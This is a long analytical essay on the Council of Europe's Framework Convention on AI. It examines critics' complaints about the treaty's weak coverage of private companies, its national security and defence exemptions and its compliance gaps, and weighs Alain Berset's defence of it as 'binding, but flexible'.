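# Criticism of the Council of Europe's AI treaty and Alain Berset's defence of it

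## The treaty and Berset's case for a flexible text

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not part of the European Union, although every EU country is a member. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and countries outside Europe have joined its treaties on cybercrime and data protection. In 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), the first binding international treaty on AI. The full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". Any state in the world can join.

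A framework convention sets general principles and lets each state choose the laws and measures that carry them out. A state that has signed is a signatory, and it becomes a Party when it also ratifies. The treaty binds its Parties once five ratifications have brought it into force. The EU became the first Party in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

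Much of the criticism of the Convention comes from people who want it to succeed. Critics make three main complaints: each state decides how far the obligations reach private companies, AI used for national security and defence is excluded, and the text contains no clear procedure for checking that governments comply. *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), makes all three but still urges the EU to ratify and promote the treaty. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, warmly welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

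Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, calls the Convention "binding, but flexible". Whether that flexibility answers the complaints depends on what the Convention requires of a Party and which parts of it are flexible.

### What a Party has to do

The Convention covers AI systems from design through use to decommissioning. It regulates activities and their effects, whatever the technology behind them, and creates no new rights. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the negotiations that draws heavily on interviews, describes the Convention as applying states' existing human rights commitments to the problems AI raises.

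A Party must hold AI activities to seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, reliability, and safe innovation. The principles are broad, but a court can use them. Hoxtell gives the example of a judge applying domestic law who relies on the Convention to stop an AI system from overriding human decisions in ways that undermine fundamental rights.

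The duties are more concrete where a system significantly affects someone's rights. If a welfare office uses AI to pick out claims for investigation, for example, claimants must be able to get information about the system and challenge its decisions before a competent authority. Anyone who deals directly with an AI must be told that they are doing so. The state must also ensure that someone repeatedly assesses the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and acts to prevent or reduce the harm. It needs a supervisory body, and its authorities should have the power to ban or suspend certain uses.

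Each Party can largely decide how to do all this, provided that its measures are proportionate to the risk. The EU will rely on its 2024 AI Act, while Switzerland prefers to work sector by sector. The Council of Europe offers an optional method for the assessments, called HUDERIA. Hoxtell expects uneven results because smaller states may lack the money for effective oversight bodies and some larger states may settle for minimal ones.

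### Breadth over depth

Work towards the treaty began in 2019, when the Council of Europe's governments made AI a priority and set up a committee to study a possible legal framework. A consultation in 2021 found broad support for a binding instrument, but respondents disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly and how strong monitoring and enforcement should be, so two of the three complaints predate the first draft.

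In 2022 a new Committee on AI (CAI), chaired by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, took over to negotiate the text. The 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) lists them all. Talks did not start in earnest until spring 2023. The European Commission had slowed them down while the AI Act was at a critical stage and the Commission was still waiting for a mandate from EU governments.

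The negotiators then had to choose between what Hoxtell calls depth, meaning how precise and prescriptive the provisions are, and breadth, meaning how many different states would find the treaty attractive enough to join. Many EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text that few states would join.

European negotiators could accept a looser Convention without weakening the rules at home, because the AI Act was going to apply in their countries whatever the treaty contained, and complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty as well. According to Hoxtell, they conceded that a more flexible and less prescriptive text was the "price" of a more global instrument. That phrase is Hoxtell's summary of their view, for which he cites one interview, and does not come from Berset's speeches. The negotiators' general preference for a more global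 treaty has better support, since Hoxtell also cites press reports from the time of the negotiations.

The Americans wanted flexibility for a different reason. Congress was still debating its approach to AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, so its negotiators had no domestic framework to bring to the talks in Strasbourg. They favoured high-level principles that would not go further than domestic policy. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for a flexible text, especially in its treatment of companies.

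Campaign groups, including AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL, wanted independent oversight, outright prohibitions on some uses of AI, and a rule that international human rights law takes precedence over national discretion. Without enforceable rights, they warned, the treaty would be only a declaration of principles. They won the duty to carry out impact assessments, in Article 16, and some language in the Explanatory Report, the commentary that accompanies the treaty. But governments kept non-state participants out of the drafting group, partly because positions had been leaking, and gave them little time to comment on the drafts they did see.

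A smaller dispute, over research and development, illustrates how the bargaining went. Campaigners wanted clear obligations from the earliest stage of a system's life, and some wanted mandatory assessments at the design stage. Government officials feared that this would stifle innovation and preferred to concentrate on deployment, where the harm occurs. The compromise recognises that risks arise during design and development, but leaves each state to decide what to do about them. Everyone could sign this, but it is hard to say what a state would have to do to breach it.

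Hoxtell concludes that the bargain probably made the Convention more durable but less effective. General principles do not need amending each time the technology changes, and governments with quite different legal systems can accept them. They also leave room for gaps and for large differences between countries. One could add that EU governments already had the AI Act, so most of what they gain from a looser text has to come from non-EU states ratifying it.

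### Berset's argument

Negotiators finished the text in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Marija Pejčinović Burić was Secretary General when the first states signed, and Bos quotes her in that role in *Britain, EU, US Sign First Global AI Treaty*. Berset, a former Swiss interior minister whom Swissinfo describes as the first Swiss to hold the post, then succeeded her. He did not negotiate the clauses that critics attack, and he cannot rewrite them because the Parties decide on any amendment or additional protocol.

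Berset can persuade governments to join the Convention, and his case for joining starts from the speed of the technology. In May 2025 he opened EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, with a story about a dinner at the Élysée Palace where someone asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, where AI would be in five years. Altman replied that he had no idea, and that five years was an eternity. Berset said that if even the people building AI cannot tell what comes next, everyone else needs something solid to hold on to, and he offered the Convention as part of it (transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening*, 2025). He returned to the point in an essay for TIME, *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, where he wrote that laws on AI "cannot apply only to the AI we know today" (quoted in a Council of Europe leaflet).

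This is a reasonable argument for general principles. A treaty that regulated chatbots as they stood in 2023 would already look odd.

The phrase "binding, but flexible" comes from a speech in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*, Berset (2026) warned of a race to the bottom in which governments compete by lowering their standards and "safeguards are treated as friction". He said the Convention covers an AI system's whole life, because risks often enter early, but does not try to slow innovation or predict every future use of AI. He also said it can work "across different legal systems, cultures, and capacities", and gave the example of Switzerland, which turns shared principles into national practice sector by sector, though it had not yet ratified the Convention.

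He also compared the Convention with the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, arguing that the organisation had recognised early that digital power without rules would undermine trust and security, and that it did the same for AI in 2024. (He said the earlier treaty was fifteen years old, but it dates from 2001, as he had correctly said at EuroDIG.) The comparison helps his case because the older treaty spread well beyond Europe, but that is not yet evidence that the new one will.

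At the United Nations in New York, Berset spoke only briefly on the subject. He presented the Convention as "open to the world" and described the challenge as one of balance, "protection with freedom, innovation with rights". In his TIME essay he warned, more sharply, that if countries fail to agree on rules, AI will end up in the hands of those "who answer to no one". This is the closest he comes in these texts to defending the treaty's breadth, because a modest common treaty looks much better if the alternative is no common treaty.

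His deputy, Bjørn Berge, made much the same case to parliamentarians in *Legal certainty and trust in AI*, a speech in Strasbourg in April 2025. He called regulation and innovation two sides of the same coin and asked members to help move ratification forward. He also described two paths, one on which technology protects and connects people and another on which it divides them. Berset used nearly the same passage at EuroDIG a month later and again in Davos, so the speeches are probably best treated as a single institutional position rather than as views reached independently.

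In London that December, Berge (2025), in *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*, stressed the breadth of participation in the negotiations, naming the United States and the EU. He went further than Berset on the treaty's strength, saying it was meant to turn democratic values into "enforceable obligations". This claim is defensible if he meant enforceable in national courts, under the laws that each Party passes. But it overstates the consequences for a government that does too little, since GPPi points out that the Parties have yet to design a procedure for that case.

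### Two kinds of flexibility

The fullest defence of the text comes from Schneider, who chaired the negotiations. In a 2024 passage that Hoxtell quotes, he argued that effective AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", a formula Berset later used.

Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a statement to the AI summit in India, explained the reasoning by comparing AI to engines. Nobody expects a single institution to govern engines. Over two centuries, countries have developed thousands of technical, legal and social norms for the machines that engines drive, the infrastructure those machines use and the people who operate them. The rules for aircraft are more alike across borders than the rules for cars, because cars mostly stay local. Schneider expects AI to be governed in the same way, with the Convention as one instrument among many. He said the Convention's principles are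 simple, but that it leaves states enough leeway to embed them in their existing legal and regulatory traditions. The resulting national systems would not be identical, but they would at least be able to work together.

Schneider's argument is a good reason to let states choose their *means*. One Party might pass a single AI law and another might change its administrative, banking and health law, but little is lost if both guarantee that a person may challenge an automated decision.

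The complaints about companies and national security concern whether the guarantee applies at all. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, differences between legal traditions explain why the route to a remedy might run through a data protection authority in one country and a civil court in another, but not why the Convention's remedies should reach that person in one Party while another Party addresses the bank's conduct by some weaker measure. This difference also weakens interoperability, since companies build and sell many of the systems that cross borders. Berset's mention of differing "capacities" perhaps supports his case a little, because a state with few regulators may struggle to supervise a whole industry. But the United States, which pressed hardest for latitude on companies, did not lack capacity.

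A better, political argument for flexible coverage is that some governments would not have signed otherwise. Hoxtell reports this argument from his interviews with negotiators. Berset does not make it in his Davos, New York or EuroDIG speeches, and he mentions neither the private-sector clause (the article that lets each Party decide how to deal with companies) nor the security exemption. Berge's two speeches also omit the clause and the exemption. In Davos Berset said that "companies cannot stand aside", but he did not discuss what the treaty requires of them. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced a separate agreement with Microsoft to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

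These silences may not mean much, because a short speech meant to win signatures is an unlikely place to go through a treaty's exemptions. They would be more likely to come up at question time in the Parliamentary Assembly, which had put its regret about companies on record. Yet the Assembly's summary of his June 2026 session, PACE's *The Council of Europe is a 'geopolitical force'*, covers Ukraine, migration and election interference but not the AI treaty. Its summary from the previous summer, PACE's *Secretary General responds to questions at the Parliamentary Assembly summer session*, doesn't mention the treaty either. Neither is a verbatim record, so a member may still have raised it.

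Those who ran the committee have addressed the trade-off more directly. On the afternoon of Berset's EuroDIG speech, Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional lawyer who then chaired the Committee on AI, spoke to a session of parliamentarians at the same forum. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Opening Plenary* (2025), he said that it was difficult to reconcile detailed rules with consensus among so many countries, and that the result was general principles and minimal obligations for the private sector. By this account, he accepted much of the critics' description of the text and defended it as what the negotiating countries could agree on.

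## Whether the treaty covers private companies

The obligations that Hernández Ramos called minimal come from Article 3(1), which sets out whose use of AI the Convention covers. Suppose a government ministry and a supermarket chain buy the same software to rank job applicants. The Convention treats the two buyers differently, although an applicant wrongly screened out loses a job either way.

### What Article 3(1) requires

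Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". In every Party, this covers the ministry and a recruitment agency that runs the software for it, and a Party cannot change that by declaration.

The supermarket falls under Article 3(1)(b), the private-sector clause, which requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" arising from companies' AI in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. Each Party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will do this. It can either apply to companies Chapters II to VI of the Convention, which include the principles, the remedies and the duty to assess risks, or take "other appropriate measures". A Party may amend its declaration at any time.

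Short accounts of the treaty often say simply that it excludes companies. Hoxtell does so in one passage, writing that the treaty "excludes private-sector and national-security applications", but he explains elsewhere that states must set out how they will deal with the risks from companies.

The claim is too strong. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, an analysis for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Babická and Giacomin conclude that the Convention does not cover companies *by default*. But "shall address" is mandatory language, so a Party that did nothing about the supermarket's software would break the treaty. A Party can only avoid applying the Convention's own principles and remedies to the supermarket.

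The two lawyers, from the International Commission of Jurists, are more worried about the second option. Neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report explains what "other appropriate measures" are or what the obligation requires in practice. They argue that this makes the law less predictable and puts the treaty's whole aim at risk, because private companies develop and use so much AI.

This seems right, and it means that it is much easier to show that a government has breached the treaty by doing nothing than by doing very little. A state could pass a strict law on hiring software, or it could publish some guidance for employers and call that appropriate. The reference to the Convention's object and purpose must rule out some responses, since the stated purpose is to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights, but it doesn't set a minimum. States can also amend their declarations,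 which adds to the uncertainty. A cautious state can start with other measures and accept the full obligations later, and a state that began with the full obligations can switch to other measures.

### Opt-in or opt-out

The clause resulted from a dispute over whether the treaty should apply to companies unless a state exempted them (an opt-out model) or only if a state chose to include them (an opt-in model).

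Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, written shortly before the last round of talks in March 2024, describes the drafts under discussion. The opt-out draft allowed only a temporary exemption for companies, which the parties would review after a few years. In the opt-in draft, governments could merely "seek to ensure" that adequate measures were in place for the private sector, wording that would have been hard to enforce.

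From the beginning, the United States said it could accept binding rules on the public use of AI but not on companies. It made an exception for contractors working for public agencies because, as Hoxtell explains, Congress had already given the executive authority over those contractors. American negotiators insisted that Washington could sign only if the treaty made coverage of companies opt-in. In January 2024, US industry lobby groups also wrote to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, to "strongly recommend against the inclusion of binding standards for private industry", which they thought would endanger the country's lead in AI.

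Canada, Japan and the UK backed the American position. Babická and Giacomin, relying on media reports, say Israel also wanted companies left out, and Swissinfo reported that the Swiss delegation preferred opt-in too. Supporters of the American position argued that conventions of this kind traditionally protect citizens from the state, not from other private parties. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US think tank, replied that with AI the greatest threat comes from private companies.

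The argument of principle is also weaker than it seems, because both models placed the obligations on governments. Even under opt-out, the supermarket would have had no direct obligations under the treaty. The state would have had to pass laws protecting applicants from the supermarket. States routinely regulate companies this way in employment and consumer law.

The European Commission wanted opt-out, partly because it matched the AI Act, which regulates public bodies and companies alike. Its officials thought the treaty had to send the message that both have responsibilities, even if each state could decide how to carry them out. The Commission lost on the default. But it won the requirement that each state declare its choice, and Hoxtell credits its resistance with keeping companies from dropping out of the treaty entirely. (He also credits it with the coverage of contractors, though by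 his own account the Americans had little trouble accepting that part.)

Hoxtell concludes that opt-in prevailed, which is true of the default. But "shall address" is much firmer than "seek to ensure", so the final clause requires more of a reluctant state than the opt-in draft did. However, it lacks the best feature of the opt-out draft, the review after a few years, so a Party that chooses other measures can keep to them indefinitely.

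Companies did not fight very hard over this. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica were among those with seats at the plenary meetings, but Hoxtell found that corporate attendance fell considerably after a consolidated draft was published in July 2023. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Their lack of interest is decent evidence that the critics read the draft correctly, since companies had the most to lose from a strict text.

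### The "loophole" and the "closed club"

The main public protest came on 5 March 2024, days before the final round of negotiations. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally, and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. More than 90 organisations and a group of academics signed the letter, and AlgorithmWatch collected the signatures with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The signatories included Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and Wikimedia Deutschland and, less predictably, the European Broadcasting Union and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. Among the academics were Sandra Wachter of Oxford and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School.

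The signatories wrote that letting states leave companies out of scope would give those companies, "including Big Tech", a blank check. In AlgorithmWatch CH's press release *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI*, Angela Müller, who runs the group's Swiss branch, spoke of a "free pass" for corporations. These phrases fit the opt-in draft better than the text that governments adopted two months later, which at least obliges each Party to act. But the press release also correctly warned of a milder outcome, in which states could choose whether to apply the Convention to companies.

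In April 2024, after negotiations had ended, the Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion on the draft. It unanimously regretted the separate approach to private companies. Drawing on a report by the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, it reasoned that this approach "creates a significant loophole" because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. The Assembly strongly called on all Council of Europe member states to choose the full obligations when they ratify. It also hoped that the Conference of the Parties, the body of member governments that will follow up the Convention, would raise standards over time through reporting and peer pressure.

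The Assembly's criticism is harder to dismiss than the open letter's because the Assembly was commenting on the finished text and otherwise liked it. Its remedy was also realistic, since any government can close the loophole for its own country with a one-sentence declaration.

Schneider had told Swissinfo before the last round of negotiations that the rules should be "conducive to innovation" and that the countries with the largest AI industries needed to join, or Europe would remain a "closed club". He said other countries would not be inclined to sign if negotiators thought only about what was good for Europe. Swissinfo objected that the committee's terms of reference called for a global view of the subject and did not require it to seek as many signatures as possible. Schneider replied that this was what the negotiating partners wanted.

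Some critics supported the aim of a global treaty but opposed exempting companies to achieve it. Tarek Naguib of the Swiss group Humanrights.ch welcomed a convention that was not "exclusively European", but thought the exemption would signal that human rights are open to compromise.

In March 2024, nobody was offering a treaty that bound every Party to regulate its companies in full, without exception, which is the kind of treaty the closed-club argument works well against. The opt-out draft would also have let the United States join and exempt its companies, at least for some years, but it would have had to do so openly. An insider told Swissinfo that opting out would have made the Americans "the bad boys", so they wanted to lower the standard for everyone. Hoxtell similarly concludes that the compromise spared Washington the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights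 treaty.

So the weaker default achieved less than Schneider's phrase suggests, unless that embarrassment would have kept the United States away, which it may have. American negotiators said they could not sign otherwise, and Hoxtell reports that opt-out risked deterring both the US and the UK. Both countries signed on the first day, but neither has ratified. A signature alone does nothing for the job applicant, so the compromise has not yet produced its benefit on this point, although the weaker default is already in the text.

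Unnamed sources also accused Schneider, as chair, and the Council of Europe's permanent staff (the Secretariat) of pushing the arguments of the US and other observer states, according to a Euractiv report cited by Swissinfo. Schneider called this unfair and said that all sides accused him of neglecting their position. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence of bias, and the clause is easy to explain without them because so many governments wanted it.

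### Three declarations

The clause leaves so much open that the declarations determine most of its effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, of which only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have made a declaration about companies. The other 18, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify to make one. The applicant whom the supermarket's software screened out would be treated differently under each of the three existing declarations.

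When it signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. Once the Convention binds Norway, it will have to treat the supermarket much as it treats the ministry. If the supermarket's ranking significantly affects an applicant's rights, for instance by marking down women who have taken career breaks, she must have the same access to information and the same chance to challenge the decision as an applicant to the ministry. She would rely on Norwegian law, because the Convention binds the state and not the supermarket, but Norway could not argue that it had chosen to handle companies another way. Babická and Giacomin, writing when there were ten signatories, noted that only Norway had made such a declaration and urged the others to do the same.

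When it ratified the treaty in May 2026, the EU also promised in a declaration to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, adding that other EU law may contribute. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the ratification, is stricter, requiring the EU to carry out the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

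This is probably the most concrete of the three routes for the applicant, because the law already exists. The AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, so its heavier duties apply. The Council also lists the EU's data protection regulation and its directive on equal treatment in employment as relevant laws, so she could bring an ordinary discrimination claim whatever happened to the AI rules.

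The EU's route has limits that Norway's lacks. EU governments wrote in the decision that the Convention and the Act coincide "to a large extent", which concedes that the overlap is incomplete. Where the Convention requires more than the Act and no other EU law fills the gap, the word "exclusively" leaves no obvious way to meet the requirement. The declaration also refers to companies that place AI on the market, make it available or use it "in the European Union". A firm that builds screening software in the EU but sells it only abroad may therefore fall outside the declaration, although the Convention covers a system's whole life, including its design.

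The other weakness is that changes to the Act can weaken the EU's promise without any change to the declaration. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Six months later the EU declared that it would meet its obligations on companies through the Act. During a postponement, the applicant keeps her discrimination claim and her data protection rights but lacks the safeguards written specifically for high-risk AI, which are much of what the Act adds for her. A delay that ended before the Convention came into force would not put the EU in breach of it. After that, a gap in the Act would put the EU in breach unless other EU law covered it.

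Ukraine took the second option when it signed in May 2025. It declared that it would "take other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities, consistently with the Convention's object and purpose, but did not name any measures. The applicant cannot tell from this whether she will have a right to information, a complaint procedure or neither. She may end up well protected because Ukraine wants to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act to do so, but the Convention would have added little to that protection.

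Ukraine's declaration also shows how little the Commission gained by securing the duty to declare. A state must specify how it intends to deal with companies, and Ukraine repeated the words of the clause. If other states do the same, their declarations will show which governments have avoided the full obligations but not what they are doing instead. Ukraine, a Council of Europe member, also chose the option that the Assembly had asked members not to take.

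If the ministry had used the software, Norway, the EU and Ukraine would all have to apply the Convention in full, regardless of these differences.

### Voluntary commitments

Switzerland has not made a declaration, but its preparations give some idea of what other measures might look like. When it signed the Convention in March 2025, it planned for officials to draft the necessary legal changes and devise measures to carry it out by the end of 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council signed Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

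In February 2026 a government advisory board met to discuss these measures under Albert Rösti, the minister who had signed the treaty. The board concentrated on voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards, and heard ideas on self-regulation from the media and energy sectors, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Participants broadly supported combining legislation with non-binding measures, reasoning that laws usually take several years and a code of conduct can start sooner. Rösti said that companies should have room to innovate but that the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer.

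Voluntary codes are a sensible stopgap but would be a weak permanent answer for companies, because a code protects the applicant only if the supermarket has signed it and keeps to it. The private-sector clause does not clearly forbid states from relying on such codes. Switzerland also intends to legislate, so people's protection will depend on whether the new law gives them a remedy against private employers or leaves that to the industries. In 2024 Estelle Pannatier of AlgorithmWatch CH said she expected more from Switzerland than "a wait-and-see attitude". Legislation is the part of the plan that would satisfy her, but it will take longer than the codes.

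The Council of Europe also works directly with technology companies. Its October 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers responsible technological development (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). An earlier Council of Europe leaflet listed Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM among the organisation's digital partners and called a "multilateral partnership" pivotal in shaping the AI treaty. This is in some tension with Hoxtell's finding that companies mostly held back once they saw how little the treaty would require of them.

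Cooperation of this kind may well improve a company's behaviour, but it cannot replace a declaration, because the Convention applies to companies only through the laws and measures of its Parties. Even if Microsoft had supplied the supermarket's screening software, the rejected applicant's rights under the Convention would still depend on which option her government had chosen.

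## The national security and defence exemptions

A Party must apply the Convention to its welfare offices and ordinary police work, but Article 3 does not require it to do so for its intelligence services and armed forces. The exemptions appear in two short paragraphs with different wording.

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and the Party's own democratic institutions and processes. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention" under Article 3(4), which sets no conditions.

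A government may choose whether to apply the Convention to its intelligence services, but if it does not, it is still supposed to respect human rights law. The Convention imposes no obligations concerning defence.

The defence exemption is the easier of the two to justify. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's remit. Babická and Giacomin object that military technology is often put to civilian use later, and that human rights law still applies in wartime. Both points are correct, but the Parliamentary Assembly had itself concluded in 2023 that rules on autonomous weapons belonged in a different forum, the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

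The reason for exempting defence does not apply to national security. In PACE's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), the report behind the Assembly's opinion, Ævarsdóttir pointed out that the Statute excludes only defence and that the Council of Europe has always dealt with the human rights aspects of national security.

### Where national security begins

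The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) explains that, under the condition in Article 3(2), security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. These activities must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society where the state's other treaties require it. The exemption applies regardless of who carries out the work, so it also covers a contractor that builds a watch list for an intelligence service.

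The Convention covers ordinary law enforcement, including action against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems to the extent that their purpose is not national security.

Before the last round of talks, AlgorithmWatch CH warned that "national security" was vague enough to cover face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. None of these is automatically exempt. Police who scan a crowd for a wanted burglar must follow the Convention, and the Explanatory Report lists border control and asylum among the uses of AI whose risks Parties should consider. But if an intelligence service uses the same cameras to search the same crowd for a suspected foreign agent, the state need not apply the Convention. Terrorism can fall under either category, because it is both a crime that police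 investigate and a threat to national security. The group's examples are best read as a well-founded warning that states could relabel other uses of AI as national security.

The government concerned first decides whether an activity relates to national security. Article 3(2) refers to a Party's own national security interests and does not define them. In SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, Kevin Townsend observed that in tense times a country can describe almost anything as relevant to national security. A Party also does not have to announce that it is using the exemption. Governments must report on what they do about companies, but Ævarsdóttir noted that they have no such duty for security.

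That leaves national courts and international human rights bodies to check whether a security service has met the condition, and they would normally do so under other laws and treaties. The Explanatory Report would help them only a little, because it opens by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis by Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, treats the report as a supplementary aid to interpretation. The report also leaves open what happens when a service breaks human rights law. One could argue that the exemption then lapses and the whole Convention applies, but the phrase "with the understanding that" gives that argument weak support.

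### The amendments that governments did not adopt

Critics mostly accepted that spies need some secrecy, but objected to the form of the exemption. The clearest statement of this objection is *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from CINGO, the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations, which ECNL represented in the negotiations. CINGO argued that human rights treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights already deal with national security by letting states restrict certain rights to protect it, provided they show that the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. It wanted the AI treaty either to leave out national security, so that courts would weigh it against rights in this way, or to mention it only as a ground for restrictions.

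Under a restriction clause, an intelligence service could justify not telling people that it had scanned their faces, since telling them might ruin an investigation. It would find it much harder to justify never having assessed how often the system picks out the wrong person. Under an exemption, it would not have to justify either decision.

The Assembly took a similar position in April 2024, proposing to delete the defence exemption and rewrite Article 3(2). A Party could then "restrict the application" of the Convention only if its activities were necessary to protect national security or defence and complied with international law. The existing text requires only that an activity be "related to" security. Ævarsdóttir based her wording partly on an option in the December 2023 draft, so the negotiators had already seen similar wording.

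She was firmer on security than on companies. For companies, she would have accepted an opt-out with conditions, and she proposed no amendment. On security, she wrote that she "cannot accept a full exemption". She had a good precedent in Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, in which European governments had already agreed to cover data processing for national security, with some exceptions but no blanket exemption.

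The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* confirms that the full Assembly, not only Ævarsdóttir's committee, asked for limits on the security exemption. The governments adopted the Convention a month later with both exemptions intact. ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) complained that they had "blatantly ignored" the calls for change, and compared the treaty to an empty eggshell. The complaint is fair, but the comparison is exaggerated, because the treaty still covers most state uses of AI, including most policing.

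### Who wanted the exemption

According to Hoxtell's interviews, American officials argued that the Convention should cover national security, even though the United States had insisted on latitude for companies.

They reasoned that any government could join the treaty. If the treaty imposed obligations on security services, a state that disregards human rights, such as China, would have to accept those obligations to become a Party. They also argued that if the treaty was to set a global standard, countries that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

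The resistance came from the EU. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not explicitly exempt national security. Member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and they got a broader exemption into the Act. The same governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, set the limits of the Commission's mandate in the treaty talks. They authorised it to negotiate on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, and Hoxtell found that they gave it no mandate to bring national security into the treaty. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position.

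People outside the talks cannot check Hoxtell's account against the official record. When Stoyanova asked the Secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that states' positions were not publicly accessible. Other sources give the account some support. Babická and Giacomin also say that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion in line with the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which summarises a Euractiv report, attributes the security and defence exemptions to the same effort to align the treaty with the Act.

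If Hoxtell is right, this exemption cannot be defended as a concession to Washington, which is the usual defence of the treaty's flexibility. Weak coverage of companies may have been necessary to get an American signature, but the United States did not ask for this exemption and argued against it. The American offer may still have been a smaller commitment than it sounds. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty, and without ratification American agencies would not have had to comply.

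Hoxtell thinks that leaving out national security made the Convention attractive to more potential signatories, and he is probably right, since the EU was the most important of them. But the American officials saw some of that wider appeal as a fault. A treaty that doesn't bind intelligence services is easier for every government to join, including those whose intelligence services are the main threat to their citizens' rights.

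Article 4(2) prevented the Commission from making commitments about French or Polish intelligence, but France and Poland, both members of the Council of Europe, were still free under that article to make them themselves. They would have had to join the Convention alongside the EU, which is now a Party on behalf of all 27 member states. That would have been more complicated, but EU governments also avoided it because they did not want the obligations.

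### What other human rights law still covers

The strongest reply to the critics is that a state keeping its intelligence service outside the Convention must still obey the other human rights treaties it has joined. The Explanatory Report names several, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and says that international law still applies to defence.

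Suppose Britain's domestic intelligence service ran live face recognition on a railway station's cameras to find people it linked to a foreign government. The system mistook a commuter for someone else, and the service repeatedly followed them. Britain has signed the AI treaty, but even if it ratified the treaty, it could rely on Article 3(2) to exempt this surveillance. The commuter could still invoke the right to respect for private life in the British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights.

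She could cite a useful precedent, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in 2021, in which campaigners challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications. The Grand Chamber found unanimously that the interception regime had violated the right to private life, as had the rules for obtaining communications data from service providers, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The judges did not forbid bulk interception as such, but they required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning protection at each stage of the process. They identified the lack of independent authorisation as one of the regime's fundamental deficiencies. Neerhut and Hutson explain in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally* that national law must also set out how an independent body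 will supervise the surveillance and how someone independent will review it afterwards.

The case concerned intercepted messages, so the court might adapt these tests for cameras. But the commuter could reasonably argue that a service secretly scanning thousands of faces also needs independent permission and review. Article 3(2) does not make European intelligence services free from all legal limits.

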